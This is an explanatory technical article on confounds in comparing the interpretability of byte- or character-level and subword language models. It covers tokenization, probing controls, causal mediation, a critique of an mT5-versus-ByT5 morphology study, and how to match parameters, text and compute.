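# Confounds in Comparing the Interpretability of Character-Level and Subword Language Models

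## What is being compared, and what counts as a confound?

Language models are neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. Nearly all large models use subword tokens, which are fragments of text, often parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of thousands of entries. A smaller group uses single characters or the bytes that encode them. Interpretability research studies what information a network's internal states contain and how the network uses it. Whether the choice of piece makes this research easier is an open question. It is hard to test because a character-level model processes longer sequences for the same text, distributes its computation differently and usually ends up with different abilities.

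### Bytes, characters and subword tokens

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and UTF-8 is the standard rule for turning characters into bytes. In plain English text every character takes one byte ("T" is 84, a space is 32), so a byte model and a character model split the text identically. *Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a byte-level model of that name, reports that characters outside the Latin alphabet usually take two to three bytes each, so there the two kinds of model split text differently.

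A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into units, and the commonest method is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, set out the procedure. Start with a vocabulary of single characters. Count every pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text, add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and replace each occurrence of the pair with it. Then count again, and stop after a chosen number of merges. Take this sentence:

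> The baker reopened the old mill, and the smell of warm bread woke us all at six.

The letters "h" and "e" stand side by side in it three times, so an early merge could create "he". A later merge could join "t" to that, and another could attach the space in front, which leaves " the" as a single unit. Real tokenizers count over far more text, and most common words end up whole. A plausible cut, made by hand for illustration, is:

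> The | baker | re | opened | the | old | mill | , | and | the | smell | of | warm | bread | woke | us | all | at | six | .

Here each word after the first includes the space before it. The sentence has 80 bytes and 20 tokens, so the average number of bytes per token, K, is 4. Measured values are similar. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.7 for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 models and 4.4 for Llama 3. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) reports 4.75 for the Llama 3 tokenizer on educational web pages. K therefore depends on both the tokenizer and the text.

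BPE chooses its units by counting pairs of symbols, without using meaning. *From Characters to Words to in Between* (Vania and Lopez, 2017) gives the example of "wants", which BPE splits into "w" and "ants", while a segmenter built to find meaningful parts splits it into "want" and "s".

### Inside the two kinds of model

Most current language models are transformers. The model gives each unit of the input a position and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for it. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions into each vector, and another step transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called an internal state. The model turns the internal states from the last layer into probabilities for the next unit.

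In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 28-layer byte transformer with one billion parameters. At that depth, the baker sentence produces 2,240 internal states in a byte model and 560 in a subword model. Nearly every interpretability method works from these states.

The figure of 2,240 applies to models that run every layer at every byte. These models are called flat, and they include the ones Wang and colleagues trained. Other byte models merge groups of bytes into patches before the main layers. In Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a small local encoder turns bytes into patch vectors, a large transformer processes the patches, and a small local decoder turns the result back into bytes. A separate small byte model estimates the uncertainty about the next byte, and a new patch starts where that uncertainty passes a threshold. Pagnoni and colleagues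 tried average patch sizes of up to 8 bytes. At 8, the baker sentence would occupy about 10 positions in the large transformer, half as many as in the subword model.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, which learns its chunk boundaries together with the rest of the model. H-Net computes a boundary score, ½(1 − cosine similarity), from learned projections of neighbouring encoder states, so less similar projections give a higher score. A new chunk starts wherever the score reaches 0.5. An extra loss term steers the average chunk length, which comes out at 4.5 to 5 bytes, about the size of a BPE token.

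*Bolmo* (2025) calls models like BLT and H-Net "latent tokenizer" models because they still tokenize, but inside the network. A feature found in their main layers is therefore a feature of patches, and a study of "byte models" that tests only these against subword models is comparing two ways of grouping letters.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers use the word for several different achievements, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

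The most modest claim is that a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's states, can read that property out of them. *Tabula nearly rasa* (Hahn and Baroni, 2019) trained recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running state along the text, on characters with the spaces removed. A probe was then trained on the states after the last letter of ten nouns and ten verbs. On the remaining words, it told nouns from verbs with 89.0% accuracy in German and 95.0% in Italian. The same test on a word-level model gave 97.4% and 96.0% when it covered only words in that model's vocabulary. When it covered all the words, with random guesses for the unknown ones, accuracy fell to 53.5% and 62.5%. Which model scored higher therefore depended on which words the test included.

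A second sense is whether someone can put into words what a single part of a model's state, such as a unit or feature, responds to. In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) found one unit in a character model that identifies word boundaries. Hahn and Baroni also found such units in networks trained on text without spaces. Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019), in *Character Eyes*, examined individual units in character-reading part-of-speech taggers across languages. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so more recent work tends to use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

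Neither result shows that the model uses what the researcher found. To test that, the researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal state with one from another run. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) studies subword models that receive their input letter by letter. It reports that the models rebuild word-level representations, and it tests whether the models depend on those representations by intervening on them directly.

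Finally, explanations differ in whether a person can follow and use them, for example to predict what the model will do with a new sentence. Familiar symbols ought to help most here, since "responds to the letter q" is easy to grasp. But an explanation that covers 80 character positions is also longer than one that covers 20 subword positions.

### The claim and the case against it

The expectation that character models are easier to interpret comes from the idea that readable input symbols might produce readable states in higher layers. Tay and colleagues make a similar claim for Charformer. At every byte position, Charformer takes candidate blocks of one byte, two bytes and so on up to a maximum, scores them with a small learned function, and mixes the block vectors in proportion to their scores. Tay and colleagues plotted the scores for the string "on subword tokenization". Single-character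 blocks scored highest mainly at vowels and spaces, and larger blocks scored highest at the consonants that begin and end a subword. They call the learned subwords "directly interpretable", though in the paper's introduction they use the weaker phrase "interpretable to some extent".

Even the stronger wording is much narrower than the general expectation. Tay and colleagues compare Charformer there with other character-level methods, not with subword models. The plotted scores come from a module below the transformer's layers, so they don't show the states inside those layers, and the plot covers only one short string. The readable part is also just a grouping of letters, and a subword tokenizer's groupings are already visible. Hwang and colleagues make a similar claim for H-Net, based on visualizations of its chunk boundaries, and the same limits apply.

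Spelling offers better support. The token "bread" enters a subword model as an arbitrary index that doesn't show that the word contains a "b". Wang and colleagues trained a byte model and a subword model, each with one billion parameters. On CUTE, a test of spelling and word manipulation, the byte model scored 99.6% and the subword model scored 76.4%. These scores measure behaviour, but a probe would very likely also recover letters more easily from the byte model.

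Letters carry little meaning, which counts against the claim. Vania and Lopez start from the morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word. "Cats" has two morphemes, "cat" and "-s", and the letter "c" is neither. A character model has to build words internally before it can do much with them, and this hurts performance. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022), in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, compared recurrent models on characters, speech sounds, word parts and words, and found that missing boundary information reduced performance by 2% to 28% in relative terms, depending on the task.

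Wang and colleagues give the most direct evidence of a byte model combining letters into larger units. When their model copied strings of English words with the spaces removed, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same few positions while writing several letters in a row. They then divided text into spans of about four bytes and, in layers 21 to 27, replaced the states within each span with their average. Performance on downstream tasks stayed close to normal without retraining, whereas the same treatment hurt their subword model in nearly every range of layers. It seems that a quarter of this byte model's layers can work on units about the size of a subword token. If the same is true of other flat byte models, the letters are readable mostly near the input, and the states that researchers most want to explain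 represent much the same things in both kinds of model.

The contrast is one of degree, because subword models assemble words too. Something in the network has to put "re" and "opened" together.

### Confounds and mediators

If a byte model scores higher than a subword model on one of these measures, the reason may be the input unit or any other difference between the two models.

Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, as in the first model in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020). For instance, a laboratory may choose both the unit and the training text, and the text may affect the score. When comparing two models, it is more useful to define a confound loosely, as any difference between them, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. For example, Wang and colleagues give their byte models extra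 input vectors for short runs of preceding bytes and an initial training phase that merges four units into one, but by default they give their subword models neither. Using bytes doesn't require these choices, and a study can remove the difference by treating both models alike. Wang and colleagues ran such ablations and found that the two additions help both kinds of model, but help the byte models more.

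Sequence length is a mediator, meaning a difference that the choice of unit causes and through which that choice affects the result. The baker sentence, for example, takes up 80 positions in a flat byte model because the unit is the byte. Cinelli and colleagues warn that controlling for a mediator blocks the effect the analyst set out to estimate.

*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example of this. A rise of one standard deviation in X raises Y by 0.35 directly and by 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 through a mediator Z. The total effect is 0.48, but an analyst who controls for Z reports 0.35. Controlling for mediators can also hide the whole effect. According to *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), analyses of education and happiness that adjust for income, occupation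 and marital status find no effect of education, while longitudinal analyses that account for the order of events do find one.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the definitions. With Y as the interpretability score and ℓ as the sequence length, they become:

- Total effect: E[Y(byte)] − E[Y(subword)], with length free to follow the unit.
- Controlled direct effect: E[Y(byte, ℓ)] − E[Y(subword, ℓ)], with length set to the same ℓ for both.
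- Natural direct effect: E[Y(byte, ℓ₀)] − E[Y(subword)], where ℓ₀ is the length that the subword model would have had anyway.

Length is hard to hold fixed in practice. If both models get 20 positions, the flat byte model reads only "The baker reopened t", while the subword model reads the whole 80-byte sentence. Fitting all 80 bytes into 20 positions requires merging them, as Gigant and colleagues did in one experiment by summing the vectors of every four bytes. The model is then no longer a flat byte model. The result can also depend on the chosen length ℓ. Pearl gives the example of a drug that works only with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated. The drug does nothing if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it works if aspirin is supplied. Similarly, bytes could make states more readable only when the model has the extra positions to work in.

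Length is the first link of a chain:

> input unit → sequence length → computation → capability → interpretability score

At K = 4, a flat byte model runs its layers about four times as often as a subword model over the same text. The extra computation affects how capable the model becomes, and a more capable model's states may be easier or harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that their best byte models predicted text better than their best subword models at equal parameter counts, but worse at equal training computation.

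Subword tokenization can also affect a model in other ways. Gigant and colleagues added its effects one at a time to a byte model with 1.7 billion parameters. Fitting four times as much text into the same computation clearly lowered the prediction error, and so did marking where subwords begin or end. Adding input parameters to imitate a large vocabulary lowered it slightly. Computing the loss per subword made hardly any difference, and training the byte model to predict whole subwords raised the error. They measured only prediction error, so their results bear on how tokenization affects capability, but not on how capability affects interpretability.

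Sequence length also affects the score directly, because many scores are averages over positions. The comma in the baker sentence is one of 20 positions for the subword model and one of 80 for the byte model, so it has four times the weight in the subword model's average. Researchers will want to remove this effect in almost any study, because it comes from how the score is calculated and not from the networks.

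Whether to control for the other links depends on the question. A developer deciding which kind of model to build needs the total effect, and should hold the training text and the rest of the recipe fixed but let length and capability vary with the unit. Someone asking whether letters themselves make states more readable wants a direct effect, and has reason to control for computation and capability too.

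Comparing only models of equal capability can itself introduce bias. Cinelli and colleagues describe how this happens when the treatment affects the controlled variable and a hidden factor affects both that variable and the outcome. Suppose that bytes make a given level of capability harder to reach, and that a researcher picks a published byte model and a published subword model of equal capability. The byte model must have had some other advantage, perhaps cleaner training text, which may also change its interpretability score. The researcher can hold the training text fixed too, but then the two models may no longer be equally capable.

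## Does comparing mT5 with ByT5 isolate the effect of the tokenizer?

Training two large models that differ only in their input unit is expensive, so researchers may want to use an existing pair that comes close. mT5 and ByT5, two multilingual models from Google, seem to be such a pair. Both have an encoder, whose layers let every position draw on the whole input, and a decoder, whose layers write the output. Both were trained to fill in gaps in web text in about a hundred languages. mT5 reads subword tokens from a vocabulary of 250,000, while ByT5 reads UTF-8 bytes.

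Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, tested how well probes could detect morphology, the way words change form to mark grammar (as "cat" becomes "cats"), in the two models. They wrote that the models "only differ in their tokenization strategies", and concluded that ByT5 represents morphology about as well as mT5 but needs more layers.

The study is dated, since its models are from 2020 and 2021. Later analyses of byte models have also used other methods. For example, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined attention patterns and averaged neighbouring states. But the problems in this study can affect any comparison of two released models.

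### The probing study

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) supplied the test material. Each example has a sentence, a target word and a label. For "I read your letter yesterday", with "read" as the target, the label is past tense. Each task has 2,000 training, 200 development and 200 test examples. No target word appears in more than one of these sets, so a probe can't score well just by remembering words.

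Dang and colleagues used 43 of these tasks, covering number, case, gender and tense in 17 languages. They froze the Base-size versions of both models and took the internal state at the last subword token of each target word in mT5 and at its last byte in ByT5. They then trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with at least one hidden layer, to predict the label from that state. For comparison, they probed fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence and builds that vector partly from the word's letter sequences.

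With states from the last layer, mean accuracy was 82.57% for mT5, 82.86% for ByT5 and 77.52% for fastText. The means for mT5 and ByT5 were close, but there were large differences in both directions on individual languages and features. mT5 led on Turkish, by 94.78% to 83.69%, and ByT5 led on Hindi, by 87.50% to 67.83%. mT5 was about eight points better on tense, and ByT5 was about eight points better on gender.

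### Noise and broken scores

Each model's mean rests on 43 × 200 = 8,600 test predictions. If a model is right 83% of the time and its errors are independent, the standard error of its mean, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

> √(0.83 × 0.17 / 8,600) ≈ 0.0041, or 0.41 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two such means is 0.41 × √2, or about 0.57 points, and the gap of 0.29 points is about half of that. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same sentences, but even if it were half as large, the gap would be only about one standard error.

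This estimate covers only the choice of test examples. Dang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so their scores also depend on each probe's random starting weights, whereas Acs and colleagues averaged ten runs. The choice of languages matters even more. When languages are weighted equally, instead of tasks, mT5 scores about 84.7% and ByT5 about 84.0%, and the variation between languages gives that difference a standard error of about 1.8 points.

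The Turkish gap is about 11 points on 400 test examples, or roughly five standard errors, which is far too large to be sampling error in the test set. The Hindi gap is also large, but it depends on a single score. mT5 scored 13.00% on Hindi case, which has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The probe may have learned the distinction but swapped the labels, or its training may have failed in some other way. If its answers were reversed, mT5's Hindi average would be 92.5%, above ByT5's, and its overall mean would rise by 1.7 points, about six times the reported gap.

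Other scores look just as suspicious. mT5 scored 8.46% on Russian gender, which has three classes. Acs and colleagues limited the imbalance between classes to 3:1, so a probe that always named the rarest gender should score about 14%. On French tense, mT5 scored 21.29% and fastText 91.08%. A fault in the probes seems more likely than the explanation Dang and colleagues suggest, which is that sentence context makes morphology harder to read in French and Russian. Acs and colleagues found very different results with two other pretrained multilingual models. A small character network trained only on the probing data beat one or both of those models in just 8 of 247 tasks, and never by much.

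The per-task table also seems to compare mT5's last layer with ByT5's average over every encoder layer. A score on 200 examples must be a multiple of 0.5%, as most of mT5's scores are. Most of ByT5's are not, including 98.55% on English number and 98.53% on English tense. Nearly all of these are consistent with an average of 19 scores, and ByT5-Base has 18 encoder layers plus an input layer. The averages by language appear to use the last layer for both models, so they are safer to compare.

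### What else differs between the models

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) tried to change mT5 as little as possible, partly to limit confounds, but they made some changes because they also wanted a good model. The table combines their figures with those in *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020). The amounts of text are calculated from the number of training steps and the average of 4.1 bytes per token.

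| | mT5-Base | ByT5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 582 million | 582 million |
| Share in vocabulary tables | 66% | 0.1% |
| Encoder / decoder layers | 12 / 12 | 18 / 6 |
| Numbers in each internal state | 768 | 1,536 |
| Width of the feed-forward step | 2,048 | 3,968 |
| Average masked span in training | 3 tokens | 20 bytes |
| Length of a training sequence | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 bytes |
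| Text processed in training | about 4.3 trillion bytes | about 1 trillion bytes |

The models in the first row have equal parameter totals, but mT5 uses far more of its parameters for its vocabulary. It needs one vector for each of its 250,000 tokens at the input and another at the output, which takes 250,000 × 768 × 2 = 384 million parameters. That leaves about 200 million for the layers, compared with about 580 million in ByT5. Using bytes makes the vocabulary table small, but using the freed parameters to widen the layers, as ByT5 does, is a design choice.

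Moving layers from the decoder to the encoder was a design choice separate from the tokenizer. Dang and colleagues mention that ByT5's encoder has three times as many layers as its decoder, but they treat tokenization as the only important difference. ByT5's developers found that the split affects performance. At the Large size, they trained one version with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers and another with 36 and 12, using mT5's layer widths for both. The version with the deeper encoder scored 2.9 to 5.2 points higher on all three of their test tasks. The same change improved mT5 by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. A fair comparison could therefore give both models a deep encoder or give each the split that suits it best, and the two designs might give different answers.

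Width seems to matter less. When the ByT5 team narrowed the layers of their Large model to mT5's widths, leaving it with 54% of its parameters, it lost 1.4 points on one task and did slightly better on the other two. These ablations measured performance on language inference, question answering and summarization at one model size, so they don't show how much the same changes would affect a morphology probe's results at the Base size.

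The masked spans also differ in length. mT5's averaged three tokens, or about 12 bytes, and ByT5's were more than 50% longer. ByT5's developers expected three-byte spans to be too easy, since the model would often only have to complete part of a word. Span length probably also affects how much a model needs to learn about word endings.

ByT5 also trained on about a quarter as much text as mT5. Both models learned from the same collection of web pages, mC4, as Dang and colleagues say, and both ran for a million steps with about a million positions per step, but a ByT5 position holds only one byte. (Separately, ByT5-Base needs 1.15 times as many operations as mT5-Base for a sequence of 1,024 positions.) The shortfall in text varies by language, because one mT5 token covers 2.5 bytes on average in Maltese and 9.0 in Khmer. A reversal between two languages could therefore come partly from how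 much text in each language the models trained on. This is a real concern because Dang and colleagues found higher accuracy in languages with a larger share of the training data.

ByT5 had more parameters in its layers and a deeper encoder, which favour it, but it was trained on less text, which favours mT5. Equal scores on morphology could mean that the input unit makes no difference, or that the other differences cancel its effect.

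*MYTE* (2024) provides a more closely matched pair than mT5 and ByT5. It introduces a byte code based on morphemes and a model called MyT5 that reads it. MyT5 uses ByT5's architecture and hyperparameters, and the paper compares it with a new ByT5 trained for the same number of steps. This removes the differences in depth, width and vocabulary size. Both models still read bytes, so comparing them can only show the effect of how bytes encode the text. The new code also shortens sequences, so the two models may have trained on different amounts of text.

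### Does ByT5 acquire morphology later?

Dang and colleagues also probed every layer. At the input layer, before any attention, morphology was easier to read from mT5 than from ByT5. ByT5's scores rose considerably after that layer, while mT5's rose less. Dang and colleagues took this to mean that a byte model may need more layers to capture morphological patterns.

Part of this result follows from the decision to probe the last unit. Suppose a subword tokenizer splits the Turkish words "evden" ("from the house") and "evin" ("of the house") into "ev | den" and "ev | in". At the input layer, the vector at each position depends only on the unit there. The probe on the subword model therefore receives the vectors for "den" and "in", which are complete case endings, while the probe on the byte model receives the vector for "n" both times. No probe could tell the two words apart from the vector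 for "n", however well the model handles Turkish.

After one layer of attention, the state at the final "n" can include information about the letters before it, so ByT5's scores should jump after that layer even if the model does nothing unusual. ByT5 may also need extra layers to assemble words from bytes. But the layer curves mix this delay with the effect of starting from the last byte, which by itself carries little information about the word. The two effects need to be separated before anyone can say how many extra layers ByT5 needs.

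Pooling is a rule for turning a word's several states into one vector. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, show that the choice of pooling rule can strongly change a result even when the model stays the same. They probed the sixth of 12 layers in multilingual BERT (mBERT), a subword model. On Finnish noun case, accuracy was 33.0% with the first subword of each word and 90.7% with the last. Finnish marks case at the end of the word, so the first subword often carries little information about it.

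The gap was even wider in lower layers, where the last piece was up to eight times as accurate as the first, and it narrowed in higher layers. A researcher who used only the first piece would have concluded that mBERT acquires Finnish case at a much later layer than a researcher who used the last piece. Using the last byte of a word at ByT5's input has a similar problem, because that byte leaves out most of the ending.

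The last unit is still a reasonable choice for higher layers. Dang and colleagues found that averaging over all the word's units instead lowered accuracy to 75.28% for mT5 and 76.40% for ByT5, and widened the gap between the models from 0.29 to 1.12 points. But the last unit isn't always best for character models. *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that in a character-level Finnish-to-English translation system, a part-of-speech probe scored 88.16% with the last unit and 94.80% with the average.

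The scores are much closer together for Latin morphology than for Finnish. *LAMB* (2026) cites averages of 80.16% for the last subword, 79.36% for the first and 77.64% for the mean. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), a study of current language models, finds that averaging over tokens hurts a probe for truthfulness but not one for sentiment.

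Alternatively, the probe can learn which units to use. Ács and colleagues' pooling study did this with attention weights, which gave the best results for morphology. The last subword had the highest weight in more than 80% of words. For a byte model, the same method could pick out the "d", "e" and "n" of "evden". At the input layer it would still lose their order, because a weighted sum of letter vectors is the same for "den" and "end" if each letter keeps its weight.

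A pooling network that reads the letters in order would solve that problem, but it could learn to assemble the word itself. In the Finnish translation system, placing a recurrent network with fixed random weights between the character states and the probe improved most of the scores by large margins. It did not help the subword version. The character states evidently held the information, but it was spread over several positions. Whether that counts as representing a word or only as keeping its letters depends on how much computation the probe is allowed to do.

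### What probe controls would catch

Researchers have developed several ways to check whether a probe's score reflects the model. Dang and colleagues used a simple one, replacing the MLP with a linear probe, and got 80.37% for mT5 and 80.61% for ByT5. The near-tie is therefore unlikely to come from the probe's hidden layer, though this check doesn't rule out other problems.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, measure how easily a probe can memorize. The researcher gives every word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is called selectivity. A small difference means the probe could have reached its score on the real task by memorizing each word's label.

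Memorization is a plausible worry because ByT5's states are twice as wide as mT5's. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier with *d* inputs can usually fit random two-way labels on up to about 2*d* examples in general position. This limit is about 1,536 examples for mT5 and 3,072 for ByT5, and the training sets have 2,000. So a linear probe could typically memorize a random labelling of the training set from ByT5's states but not from mT5's.

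The control would not work on this dataset unchanged, because no target word appears in both the training and test sets. Any probe's test accuracy on random word labels would be close to chance. The researcher would have to let some words appear in both sets. Even then, selectivity at the lowest layer would depend on the input unit. A probe can easily memorize the label of a word that is a single mT5 token, but in ByT5 the word's last byte is hardly enough to identify it, so the control would subtract more from mT5's accuracy.

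Description-length probing, from Voita and Titov (2020), measures how much effort the probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the model's states. The first block of *t*₁ labels goes without any help from a probe. The researcher trains a probe on that block, uses its predictions to encode the next block, retrains on everything sent so far, and continues. With *K* possible labels the total cost in bits is

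> L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(correct labels in the next block | states, probe trained so far).

Without a probe, sending the labels for 2,000 examples takes 2,000 bits if the two labels are equally common. A probe that learns the distinction from a few dozen examples greatly reduces that total, while one that needs most of the data saves much less, even if both finish at 98% accuracy. This measure would help with languages such as English and Hebrew, where both models score about 98% and accuracy barely distinguishes them. It would also expose the Hindi result, because a probe that assigns high probability to wrong labels takes more than 2,000 bits.

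Untrained encoders are the best check on the pooling problem. Acs and colleagues probed mBERT with all its weights randomized. Accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 90.4% for the trained model and 41.0% for always guessing the most common label, so the random model had more than half of the trained model's advantage over guessing. With only the layers randomized, accuracy was 73.5%. Probes can beat guessing on an untrained model because random vectors still differ from one token to the next, so a probe can learn which tokens go with which labels.

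Running untrained copies of mT5 and ByT5 through the same layer-by-layer test would show how much of the gap at the input comes from the unit and the pooling rule alone. If untrained mT5 also led untrained ByT5 there by a similar margin, the early lead would be little evidence of what either model had learned. Subtracting the untrained scores is only a rough correction because, as Acs and colleagues point out, probes on random models may rely on word identity while trained models hold more abstract information.

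Acs and colleagues' small character network is a useful second baseline. It averaged 85.0% over their 247 tasks with no pretraining, so a model can solve much of this material from letters and 2,000 examples alone. A byte model's probe should beat such a network on the same tasks before its score counts as evidence that the model has learned morphology.

All these controls apply to the probe or its input. The deeper encoder, longer masked spans and a quarter as much training text shaped the models' weights, so separating their effects from the effect of using bytes requires new training runs.

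## Can parameters, text and compute be made equal at the same time?

A researcher training a new pair of models can give both the same training task and the same split between encoder and decoder, which mT5 and ByT5 did not share. But a flat byte model can match a subword model on any two of parameter count, amount of text and training compute, not on all three.

### The arithmetic

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. During training, each parameter in a transformer's layers takes part in about six of them per position: two while the model makes its prediction, and four while the training procedure works out how to correct the parameter. If the layers have N parameters and the text has B bytes, at K bytes per token, the training compute is roughly

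> C ≈ 6 × N × B / K.

Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, use this approximation for models with anything from 1 to 12 bytes per position. Take layers with 300 million parameters and a text of 10¹⁰ bytes:

> Subword model, K = 4: 6 × (3 × 10⁸) × (2.5 × 10⁹) = 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs
>
> Byte model, K = 1: 6 × (3 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

If N and B are the same for both models, the byte model always needs K times as much compute.

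Attention widens the gap, because the formula leaves out the compute needed to compare each position with the others. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts these comparisons separately, adding 12 × width × window length operations for each layer and position during training, where the window is the text the model can attend to. A transformer with 24 layers of width 1,024 has about 300 million parameters. If the subword model has a window of 2,048 tokens and the byte model has one of 8,192 bytes, so that both cover the same text, the byte model needs about seven times as much compute.

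The parameter count also depends on whether it includes the vocabulary tables. At width 1,024, a table of 49,152 subwords has about 50 million parameters and a table of 256 bytes has about 0.26 million. These counts double if the model has separate input and output tables. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), models with 25 identical layers have 1.81 billion parameters with a subword vocabulary and 1.29 billion with bytes. To equalize the totals, the researcher has to give the byte model larger layers, as ByT5's developers did.

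The next table shows the options for a byte model when the subword model has 300 million parameters in its layers, another 50 million in one shared vocabulary table, and 10¹⁰ bytes of training text. The compute figures use the simple formula and cover only the layers.

| What is matched | Parameters in the byte model's layers | Text (bytes) | Compute (FLOPs) | What is left unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
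| Layers and text | 300 million | 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Four times the compute |
| Total parameters and text | 350 million | 10¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | Larger layers, nearly five times the compute |
| Compute and text | 75 million | 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | A quarter of the layer parameters |
| Compute and layers | 300 million | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | A quarter of the text |
| Compute only | 150 million | 5 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | Half the layer parameters, half the text |

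Published comparisons use different rows of this table. ByT5 and mT5 trained on the same number of positions, so ByT5 got about a quarter as much text. Slagle (2024) points out in *SpaceByte* that a comparison of MambaByte, another byte model, with its subword counterpart matched parameters and text but gave MambaByte roughly four times the compute.

Shrinking the layers to a total of 75 million parameters also changes the model's shape. The researcher can halve the width to 512 and keep all 24 layers, or keep the width and cut the model to six layers. Either choice changes the states that an interpretability method examines.

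Patch models can nearly match subword models on parameters, text and compute at once, because their large transformer runs once per patch rather than once per byte. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a subword model and a four-byte patch model on the same 10¹⁰ bytes. The models' total parameters were within 4.7% of each other and their compute within about 2%. This result, like those from other patch models, doesn't carry over to flat byte models.

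### How Wang and colleagues trained their models

The largest set of results on these trade-offs for flat models comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained byte and subword models from scratch on ClimbMix, a large text collection. The subword tokenizer has 49,152 entries and averages 4.56 bytes per token. In both kinds of model, one layer in four uses ordinary attention and the rest use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of earlier positions and needs the same compute at each position however long the text is. This avoids much of the extra attention compute that long byte sequences would otherwise require.

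By default, the byte models also had three features that the subword models lacked:

- **Token-superposition training.** During the first 30% of training updates, the model averages the vectors of four neighbouring units into one position and predicts the next four units without regard to their order. The rest of training is normal. The model therefore reads 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 times as much text for the same number of positions.
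- **Hash embeddings.** At each byte, the model also looks up vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes. A hash function assigns each run of bytes to one of 32,768 slots in a table, so different runs can share a vector.
- **Wider convolutions.** Each Gated DeltaNet layer has a short filter that mixes neighbouring positions. It covers 16 positions in the byte models and 4 in the subword models.

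Hash embeddings affect interpretability as well as performance. At the "d" of "bread", the last five bytes spell the whole word, so the model receives a vector for "bread" from the hash table before its first layer, though other byte sequences that hash to the same slot share that vector. A probe can therefore find the word at that position even if the layers did nothing to assemble it. A study of how byte models build words from letters would do better to leave hash embeddings out.

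### What their scaling fits show

Wang and colleagues measured performance in bits per byte (BPB), a model's total prediction loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower is better. They trained models of many sizes with fixed compute budgets and fitted the results with

> L = E + a × M^(−α) + b × V^(−β),

where L is the loss in BPB, M is the training compute per position and V is the number of bytes the model reads during training. They estimated the other five numbers separately for each kind of model and training recipe. A larger model has a higher M, but it can process fewer positions on the same budget, so every budget has a best model size.

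These fits produced the result mentioned earlier, that byte models predict text better at equal parameter counts but worse at equal compute. Wang and colleagues also report that the best byte models used about 3.2 times as many bytes of text per parameter. (The paper's introduction gives a range of about 1.5 to 3 times.)

Their published coefficients show where these differences come from. The models below are the best ones according to those coefficients for a budget of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The parameter counts include the output table but not the input tables.

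| Model | Parameters | Text (billion bytes) | Bytes per parameter | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte, plain | 439 million | 18 | 41 | 1.054 |
| Byte, with superposition and hashing | 339 million | 43 | 127 | 1.024 |
| Subword, plain | 1,045 million | 41 | 40 | 0.997 |
| Subword, with superposition and hashing | 981 million | 84 | 85 | 0.984 |

These are points on fitted curves, and Wang and colleagues did not train these exact models. They mainly compare the byte model with both additions to the plain subword model. At this budget the two process almost the same amount of text, and the ratio is 3.2 because the byte model has a third as many parameters.

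Most of that ratio comes from the recipe. Without either addition, the two kinds of model have nearly the same optimum, about 40 bytes per parameter. When both kinds use both additions, the ratio is about 1.5. The result without additions is consistent with Limisiewicz and colleagues' finding that the optimum for English stays near 60 bytes per parameter however many bytes each position covers.

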